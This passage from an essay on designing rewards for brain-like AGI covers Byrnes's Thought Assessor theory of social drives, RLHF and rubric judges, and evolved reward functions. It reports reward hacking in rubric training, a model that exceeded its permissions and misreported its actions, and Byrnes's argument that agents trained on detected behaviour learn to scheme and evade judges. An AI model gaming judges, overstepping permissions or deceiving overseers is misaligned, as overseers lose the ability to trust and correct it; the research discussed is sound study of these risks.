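| A spider runs along the garden wall | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A spider runs across the silent basement | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |

Now someone says, "There's a spider behind you." The brainstem detector doesn't respond, because no spider is in view. But the word activates the spider concept, and the Thought Assessor outputs 0.875. If the brainstem triggers a flinch whenever this output is above 0.5, the person flinches. The genome supplied a detector, a reflex and a learning rule, but no information about where the spider concept would form.

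Patel asked how the predictor could respond correctly to a spoken warning when it had never had a label for one. Marblestone answered that the predictor generalises because its inputs are so different from the detector's. The detector receives only crude visual features, while the cortex may use the same concept for a live spider, a book about spiders and the word "spider".

The learner in the toy version could also lose its fear. If the flinch counts as zero after the warning because the detector found nothing, the error is −0.875 and the spider weight falls to about 0.44. The next warning would then have no effect. If the flinch counts as one because the person did flinch, the weight rises to about 0.94, and false alarms could sustain the fear indefinitely. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids such problems by changing the learning rate. In his example, the Thought Assessor learns only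 while the person is paying attention to what is in view. Imagined or remembered spiders can still set it off, but they don't change its weights.

Attention also helps determine which concept gets the credit. After the first event in the table, music had as much weight as the spider. In Byrnes's example, a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision, and they might learn to fear the singer. He thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's eyes and attention onto the spider, so the daydream has stopped by the time the Thought Assessor learns.

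*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why an ordinary value function could not do the same job, even though it also learns to associate spiders with punishment. Suppose that only the sight of a spider produces punishment. A person who sees one and closes their eyes stops receiving punishment, so their value function gradually learns that hidden spiders are harmless. A Thought Assessor prevents this by feeding into the reward function itself. The belief that a spider is nearby then continues to produce real punishment, so the value function does not unlearn the fear.

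A brain might have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, according to Marblestone's account of the theory in *Asterisk*. One would predict overall reward, while others would predict reactions such as goosebumps, crying or running away. For example, Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no real threat, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor could learn to predict laughter from more and more abstract situations, including jokes.

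If this is how it works, a short inborn reward function can produce a much larger and more complex set of desires. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* makes the rough guess that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

### Evidence from models and animals

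The computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which progressed from detecting moving objects to recognising hands and then gaze, is evidence that crude inborn detectors can bootstrap more advanced concepts. Marblestone notes that a child could in turn use gaze to learn to attend to the same things as a parent, which helps with imitation and with understanding other minds. But the model only learns to recognise things, so it supports the idea that inborn detectors can guide learning without testing whether rewards can respond to the concepts learned.

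Songbirds provide better evidence for that link. A young bird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, and then practises thousands of times. Marblestone reports that dopamine neurons in the young bird's brain signal whether each note is closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a song the bird had to learn and on the social situation. Marblestone suggests that the bird has something like a Thought Assessor for matching the tutor. However, evolution might have built a special circuit for comparing songs, in which case songbirds would not show that brains can attach inborn reactions to any concept they learn.

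Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. Even a tiny brain can therefore use many separate training signals, as the theory requires, although a fly's associations are much simpler than a concept like "colleague".

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that seem to produce a kind of loneliness. Isolation puts the mouse in an unpleasant state, which makes it seek other mice and interact more when it finds them. Researchers have also found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting, as Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. These findings support the claim that social drives, like hunger, begin in the Steering Subsystem. They don't explain how a person can feel lonely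 in a crowded room, which must depend on what that person believes about the crowd.

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He told Patel that it is very speculative and hard to turn into a graduate student's next experiment. Each of these findings fits the theory, but nobody has yet traced the whole path in one animal, from an inborn detector through a learned concept and back to a reward.

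### From spiders to sympathy

Byrnes's account of social drives uses the same parts. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of one's own species). A Thought Assessor learns to predict this signal, so thinking about an absent friend can trigger it too.

Sympathy also requires a way to tell how the friend feels. The hypothalamus can't use most of the cortex's information about other people. For example, it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because it has no signal for saxophones. But it has signals for pleasure, pain and stress, and the brain's Thought Assessors have learned to predict these from the person's own feelings. Byrnes suggests that the brain reuses these predictors for other people.

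When a man notices Zoe, his brain stops attending to the sensations from his own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of his cortex that models bodily feelings can settle on whatever fits his other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she seems tense, it represents tension, which activates a Thought Assessor trained on his own stress. Because the "conspecific" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats this stress as hers.

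The brain has to distinguish Zoe's stress from the stress she causes the man. Suppose she is a tyrannical boss. One Thought Assessor, which takes its inputs from vision, learns to predict the man's stress whenever she approaches, however cheerful she looks. Another takes its inputs from the model of bodily feelings and responds when Zoe seems stressed. The second must learn only while the man is attending to his own body. Otherwise, it would learn that Zoe is often stressed when he isn't, and it would stop responding to her stress.

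The Steering Subsystem then turns the result into a reward. It takes into account whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes links to a brief jump in the person's own arousal. As a simplified formula,

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. If a friend's disappointment counts as −0.6 and the encounter has an importance of 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 1 × −0.6 = −0.3. The same disappointment in an enemy gives +0.3, which is schadenfreude.

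Byrnes thinks this circuit also produces the wish for approval, because it responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about the one they are looking at. A child whose circuit often responds in this way will learn to want people to be pleased with them, as well as wanting them to be happy in general. *Social drives 1* therefore divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

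| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting the friend to be happy | Approval: wanting the friend's good opinion |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: enjoying the enemy's misfortune | Provocation: wanting to pick a fight |

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes many behaviors to the reward people get from approval, including taking credit, avoiding blame, seeking prestige and following norms. People can also get a faint version of this reward just by imagining how they look to others. He identifies this with pride, and wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did it 10,000 times a day.

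If he is right, an engineer could get several social motives from one circuit and would have fewer circuits to write, though Byrnes expects separate ones for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared. The evidence for this circuit is weak. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require it to read the other rat's feelings.

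### What an engineer could copy now

Much of the general method uses ordinary machine learning. Engineers can already build detectors for faces and voices, train a small network to predict a signal from the internal activity of a larger one, and switch the small network's learning rate on and off. They could probably give a learning program a fear of spiders that also responds to the word "spider".

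This would still be an unusual reward. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of Byrnes's notes, says that almost every reward function in the AI literature depends only on behaviour and the state of the outside world. Rewards for curiosity are an exception, since they depend on what the learner expected. Human social drives also depend on what a person is thinking, and Byrnes compares them to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. In principle, a reward that depends on thoughts could respond to an intention to deceive, even if nobody caught the lie.

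Many safety researchers think it is dangerous to train a system this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Google described a similar result in its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, a misapplied penalty led the model to discuss its shortcuts less but did not reduce how often it took them.

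A brain-like design might be less vulnerable, because its cortex would learn concepts by predicting what happens next, and hiding a concept from the reward function would not improve those predictions. But the learner would still have some control over what it thinks about, and people use this kind of control over their own thoughts to avoid unpleasant sympathy. They look away from someone who is suffering, decide the person is an enemy, or persuade themselves the person is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking. His explanations include approval, since it is pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate, and anxiety, which can hold a person's attention against their will.

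### What is missing

An engineer who wanted to copy the human social drives would first need to know what triggers them. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that represent friend and enemy. He guesses that they are two of the hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. He is also unsure how the brain decides who counts as a friend, but suspects it depends partly on whether good things happen when that person is around.

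An engineer could avoid this question by fixing the setting at "friend", which would remove schadenfreude and the wish to pick fights. Byrnes thinks this might be a good idea. He isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would be enough reason to. But his circuit detects other people's emotions by using the learner's own, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread it in others. He therefore suspects that an AGI would need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

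The same reasoning applies to other feelings. A machine without anything like pain would have no pain Thought Assessor to reuse when a person was hurt. So an engineer might not be able to add sympathy without also adding much of the human emotional range, including drives that have no other use in a machine.

The circuit also leads the learner to assume by default that other people feel as the learner would in their place. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game, and beams even after the adult has said twice that he doesn't care. People correct such mistakes as they learn more about others. A machine whose likes and dislikes were very different from a person's would have more to correct.

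Byrnes regards the inborn detectors and the Thought Assessors as "rock-solid", feels fairly good about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, and calls the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. He has already revised some of them. He used to think people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important, such as a boss they only mildly like. Other researchers may place less of the reward function in the genome. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores how much of it could come from social learning and from conditioned reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding through its association with an existing reward.

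The theory is also flexible enough to explain many results, which makes it hard to test. A commenter on *Social drives 1* asked about envy of a friend's success, admiration for an enemy and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes had an explanation for each, but the commenter couldn't tell whether the explanations all came from one consistent model. The commenter proposed several psychology experiments, including one on whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a performer looks at.

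Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle anything. If performers who looked at the audience more were more afraid, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they were less afraid, that frightened performers avoid looking. He would rather find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its neurons send their signals, and study each of those places. A complete map of the brain's connections would make this easier.

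In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex learns and asks him what reward function to write, a question he can't yet answer. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he says he has "strong concerns" that an approval drive won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

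One concern is that the learner might break rules when it is sure nobody will find out. People often still feel uneasy about breaking a rule in secret, much as they might feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. But *Social drives 2* gives reasons to expect that people will break rules more readily when they are confident of getting away with it. Another concern is that a very capable AGI might be able to satisfy its wish for approval by surrounding itself with flatterers, as powerful people can.

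## Taking rewards from human feedback and language models

An engineer who can't reproduce the human wish for approval might still use human approval itself as a reward. People can rate a machine's behaviour, and a language model trained on human writing can often predict their ratings. It can usually tell a kind reply from a cruel one, or spot a lie in a transcript. The engineer could therefore have the model rate a learner's behaviour and use those ratings as the reward.

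If this works, engineers can borrow steering signals from human data much as they borrow knowledge, and there is less reason to think that rewards are the hard part. It would also get around Byrnes's complaint that a programmer can't write "be honest" in code, because putting a question to a language model takes one line of code:

reward = judge("How honest was the agent, from 0 to 10?", transcript)

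The detector behind this line has billions of parameters, but other people have already trained it.

### How developers turn judgments into rewards

Developers of language models already use rewards of this kind. The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a pretrained model. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. The developers then train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score.

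To fit the scores to people's choices, developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)/β))

R_A and R_B are the scores, and β sets how noisy people's choices are. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and β is 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to the remaining 27%. If the person chooses B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 73%, because that choice was more surprising. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so the reward model learns how answers compare, but its scores have no natural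 zero.

The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its account of the method. For each answer,

adjusted reward = score − c × ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

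where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a plain answer scores 2 and is as likely as it was before training, while a gushing answer scores 3 but has become 1,000 times as likely. With c at 0.2, the gushing answer gets 3 − 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.6, so the plain one now earns more. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text it learned from people.

### Constitutions and rubrics

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now leave much of the judging to language models. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a list of general principles. OpenAI has a written specification of how its models should behave. Developers write such documents in English and rely on the judging model's understanding of words like "harmful".

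General principles give little guidance about whether a particular medical answer is good, so many developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer earns a criterion's weight by doing something desirable or avoiding something undesirable, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight.

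For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining both the possible causes and the tests a doctor would run, and 2 for not suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that recommends an ambulance, explains only the causes and doesn't suggest waiting gets

(5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check of a maths answer is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can also improve on such checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps even when the final answer is correct, and reports an experiment in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

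These methods have helped turn pretrained models, which only continue a text, into assistants that usually answer questions politely and refuse some harmful requests. They don't require a theory of human social drives. To make language models into useful assistants, engineers have borrowed a good deal of human judgment.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

A judge only approximates what people want, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score of an AI judge as

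score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or assurances that the answer is correct. Suppose a short, accurate answer has a quality of 7 and gets no bonus from the bias, while a long, partly wrong one has a quality of 5 and gets a bonus of 3. The judge scores them 7 and 8, so training makes the worse answer more likely.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this develops during training. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, so they used one fixed reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers to score well on those models. The stand-in's scores rose at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift from the original language model, so doubling the improvement took four times the drift. Beyond a certain point the stand-in's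 scores fell, even though scores from the reward model used in training kept rising.

Larger reward models delay the problem. The size of the model being trained made little difference, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites a later study of methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, the problem was milder in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. Developers can also collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but the gains shrink each time.

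Collecting more preferences at the start helps surprisingly little. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest. At best, training can find the best answer among those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant to the question, the limit would be

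improvement ≤ √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations.

With 600 comparisons this is 3.8, and with 300,000 it is 5.2. Doubling it again would take more than 10²² comparisons.

The team tested the prediction by training small reward models on the preferences of a much larger one, with 70 billion parameters, that stood in for people. For each question, they generated 8,192 answers and had the small model choose the best from samples of various sizes. As they increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the highest true quality they could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well as the predicted curve. They also derived a rule that developers should let a model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data. The experiment involved no human judges, and the researchers selected among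 finished answers without retraining the model that wrote them.

### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

Rubrics make the judge's task more specific, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that models still learn to exploit them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in training then scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

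Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until training ended.

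The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. In about a third of 53,447 cases, a criterion required two things and the judge gave full credit when only one was present. In the chest-pain example, this mistake would raise the score from 0.7 to 1. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare its answers with those of the original model. When the panel used the rubrics, it favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubrics, they favoured the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

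| Quality of the answers | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The researchers suspect the cause is that rubrics usually reward answers for including things, such as facts or disclaimers. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight in their rubrics, while less than 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. However, the team ran each version of the training only once, and the panel consists of language models that might share some of the judges' biases.

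An engineer designing a reward for a brain-like learner would have the same difficulty with a written constitution. The language model judging by it might understand every word and still reward the learner for behavior that its writers never thought to forbid.

Researchers have found several partial remedies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) suggests training several reward models and trusting their scores less when the scores differ. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out grading criteria at random during training, which should make it harder for the model to tailor its answers to the judge.

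Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores didn't show when to stop, because they kept rising until the end or very close to it.

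### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in safety tests. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two tests in which it did worse than its predecessor (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

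Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is potentially dangerous because it is hard to correct. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. He notes that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

None of these accounts gives a cause. The model may have learned to exploit a judge, rewards for completing tasks may have taught it to ignore limits, or something else may have gone wrong. So the case is weak evidence about reward models in particular. But it shows that one of the most experienced developers, with all these methods available, could still produce a model less honest than the one before. The tests found the problem before release, which suggests it was not very well hidden.

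### Byrnes's case against borrowed judgment

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are generally well behaved. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes this mostly to pretraining, in which models learn decent behaviour by imitating people. RLHF then selects some of the patterns they already have.

He illustrates this with made-up figures for a model's chance of answering a hard maths problem correctly. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after training with automatic checks. Pretraining raises the chance by 47 orders of magnitude and the later training adds about two and a half, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

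A brain-like learner, which does not automatically imitate people, has no such starting point. Its reward has to build all of its behaviour, whereas RLHF only has to adjust what a model already does. Byrnes therefore thinks the drift penalty can't be used here. The penalty preserves abilities that a language model gained in pretraining, but a brain-like learner begins by moving at random, and penalising it for departing from that would keep it from learning anything useful. The other remedies have a similar weakness, because they mostly work by limiting or stopping the optimisation.

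Byrnes also expects the failures to be much worse in a brain-like agent than in a language model. If developers optimise a language model too hard against a reward model, it may print the word "bean" over and over, which is useless but harmless. A brain-like agent could form long-term plans and succeed at the first attempt. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that an agent able to fool a human observer could also fool a network trained on human ratings, and probably more easily, since such networks give strange outputs for inputs unlike their training examples. An engineer could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but that would also rule out original ideas.

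Byrnes's deeper objection is that even a very good judge can punish only what it detects, so the agent learns to dislike getting caught, as it would with a hand-written penalty for lying. Developers might set traps, giving the agent false opportunities to break the rules and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail, but he hasn't learned to dislike escaping, so he will still escape if a riot leaves the gate open and the guards gone.

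Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has suggested that the judge should get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might then catch enough bad behaviour to keep an equally capable agent from going very far wrong. But they would miss some of it, and he thinks the agent would still want to break the rules whenever it was sure it wouldn't be caught.

For a brain-like AGI, he would prefer a reward function that people can read. He guesses that the genome produces compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable Python. He thinks this code must respond to what the learner thinks and does, as in his theory of sympathy. A judge that sees only a transcript can't respond to the learner's thoughts. But nobody has written this code yet, and thousands of engineers can already use a language model as a judge.

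### The replies to Byrnes

Some critics think he gives reinforcement learning too little credit for the behaviour of current models. Human writing includes cruelty, fraud and propaganda as well as kindness, so pretraining gives a model the potential for all of them. On this view, alignment comes mainly from later training, which selects the behaviour users see. The two sides could agree on every fact about the training and still disagree about how much credit each stage deserves. Pretraining makes both honest and dishonest answers likely enough that a small amount of further training may be sufficient to select one over the other.

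Byrnes replies that the choice can't distinguish reliably good behaviour from good behaviour that would stop if the model had a chance to misbehave. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably decent, 5% is decent only while somebody is watching, and 35% is rude or incoherent. RLHF removes the last group, so the other two grow to 92% and 8%, but their ratio is still 12 to 1. He thinks the ratio starts out favourable because people who write kindly are seldom plotting anything. Rewards for completing tasks could then worsen the ratio, because cheating is sometimes the easiest way to succeed. He cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

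Critics also suggest that engineers could use the same judges or models in a brain-like system. They might build the learner around a trained language model and attach rewards to concepts it already has, such as honesty. This would avoid much of the difficulty of finding unlabelled concepts in a brain. The system would also be less brain-like, since the cortex learns from scratch, and might then keep some of the decency that comes from imitation.

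A language model couldn't supply all the rewards for a learner that starts from nothing. In the first weeks of training, the agent's behaviour would be mostly random twitching, so a model used to judge honesty or kindness would have nothing to assess. The engineer would still need curiosity, or something like it, to get the agent to act meaningfully. The language model would also come without a developmental schedule. Engineers can therefore use it mainly as a substitute for the social drives, and it works differently from those drives.

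### Evidence that could settle it

The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to a related argument that advanced AI would turn on humanity. It cites as direct evidence that millions of people use AI models every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. It argues that the other side explains this evidence away. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer put a similar point to Byrnes after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly.

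In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes answers that today's language models are no evidence either way about the systems he worries about, because those systems would work differently. This is reasonable if such systems are brain-like learners. But it means that good behaviour from current models could not change his mind about brain-like AGI, so a useful test has to vary something the two sides disagree about.

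Byrnes says that concern about deception in language models should rise if reinforcement learning comes to account for a large share of their ability. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning with the same judge, then measuring how often each copy breaks the rules when it has good reason to think nobody will check. Byrnes would expect the rate to rise with the amount of training. If it stayed flat or fell while the models became much more capable, his critics would have a strong case. GPT-6.1 Astra's results fit his expectation, but they come from one model, and OpenAI hasn't described its training in enough detail to show what caused them.

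Researchers could also hold the judge fixed and make the learner more capable. Results so far are mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved credit rose by about 25 percentage points, much as it had with the 7-billion-parameter model. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites other experiments in which more capable agents often earned more of a badly specified reward but less of the true one. Mahmoud's models had all learned from human text first, so their results can't show what a learner without that background would do.

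A closer test would train agents in a simulated world with no human data, use a language model to judge them, and gradually make them better at planning. Byrnes predicts that they would exploit the judge more skilfully and in ways that are harder to spot. If they instead behaved well even where the judge could not see them, that would be the best evidence so far that engineers can take values as well as knowledge from a language model. But if simple agents passed, he could still argue that they weren't yet capable enough to deceive anyone.

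The dispute would matter less if nobody needed a brain-like learner. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether a model could learn how people invent things by imitating them over long projects, without becoming ruthless. If such a model made original discoveries with only light reinforcement learning after the imitation, it would have learned both its abilities and its manners from people.

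## Searching for rewards and developmental schedules automatically

An engineer who wants a brain-like learner could automate much of the work. The human reward function evolved without anyone understanding it. Variations arose, and those whose owners left more offspring became more common. A program can do something similar with two loops. The outer loop generates a reward function, and the inner loop trains a new agent under it for a simulated lifetime and measures how well the agent does. The outer loop then uses the result to generate the next reward function. An engineer could search for a developmental schedule in the same way.

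### How the two loops work

The search needs a definition of the best reward, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied. For a given kind of agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is

r* = the r with the highest average F(h).

Here h is the history of one agent's life as it learns under the reward r, and F is a fitness function that scores the whole life. The average covers many lives in different environments. The agent learns only from r and the outer loop uses only F, so r and F can be quite different. For natural selection, F is roughly the number of offspring, while r includes drives such as hunger.

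The outer loop gets very little information from each life. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, point out that evolution receives a single value for each individual, while a learning animal gets constant feedback from its senses. Their review describes a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which learning makes the evolutionary search easier. An organism has 20 possible connections, each present or absent, and gains nothing unless all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million, and evolution without learning can only search them at random.

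Hinton and Nowlan then added genes that left connections open for the organism to set by trial and error during its life. An organism born with 10 correct connections and 10 open ones has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings to try, while one born with 15 correct and 5 open has only 2⁵ = 32. The organism with fewer open connections usually succeeds sooner and leaves more offspring, so evolution can build on partly right answers. A search for rewards may benefit less from this effect, because genes and learning set the same connections in the model, whereas a reward function affects an agent's connections only indirectly.

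### Ackley and Littman's simulated world

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman let agents evolve their own way of judging outcomes. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls to bump into and carnivores to avoid. Each one inherited two small neural networks. An action network chose its movements and went on learning throughout its life. An evaluation network, which never changed after birth, judged how good the current situation was. At each step the agent computed

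reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

and became more likely to repeat an action if the result was positive, or less likely if it was negative. No programmer told the agents that food was good. Those that found enough of it lived to reproduce, and their offspring inherited both networks with some mutations.

Ackley and Littman compared these agents with others that had only evolution, only learning, fixed random networks, or no network, in which case they wandered at random. Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest. But their paper contained no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the experiment. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each condition, stopping any population still alive after 2,000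 steps.

| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Learning accounted for most of the improvement over fixed networks, and adding evolution gained another 61 steps. Evolution alone did worse than wandering at random. But 2,000 steps leave time for few generations, and Ackley and Littman had let populations evolve for far longer. The new results therefore show how quickly learning helps, not how good an evolved evaluation could become. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo gained more by replacing the agents' neural networks with short lists of if-then rules. Populations that both evolved and learned then lasted 1,277 steps on average.

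Ackley and Littman also studied which genes mattered at different times in one long-lived population. Genes that are important for survival change slowly, because most mutations in them are harmful and die out. Early on, selection conserved the genes that made agents judge plants to be good, while the genes for moving towards plants changed more freely. Later the pattern reversed, because agents were by then born tending to approach plants and no longer needed to like them to learn to do so. The inborn behaviour also shielded bad evaluations from selection, since an agent that acted well from birth could survive with poor judgment.

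This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution gradually builds in something that individuals used to learn. It suggests that innate knowledge can later replace an inborn reward, at least for something as simple as approaching food. But the evaluation network was partly knowledge already. Singh and colleagues note that it acted as a secondary reward, the kind that an ordinary agent has to learn as part of its value function. An agent rewarded for moving closer to a plant has inherited the information that plants lead to food.

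### When the best reward differs from the goal

Singh and colleagues searched for primary rewards instead. In their first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry, and eating relieved its hunger for only one step. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

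The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some other reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so much that the agent kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

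An agent with unlimited time wouldn't need the penalty, because Q-learning, the standard algorithm it used, would eventually learn from the reward for food alone that drinking makes eating possible. But each agent lived for only 75,000 steps, and the penalty got it to the water sooner. The outer loop built the fact that water is worth having into the reward function because it was true in every life. Each agent still had to learn where the water was.

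The best reward function depends on the learning algorithm as well as the goal. An engineer who improves the algorithm may have to search for a new reward function, since the old one could contain hints that the improved algorithm doesn't need.

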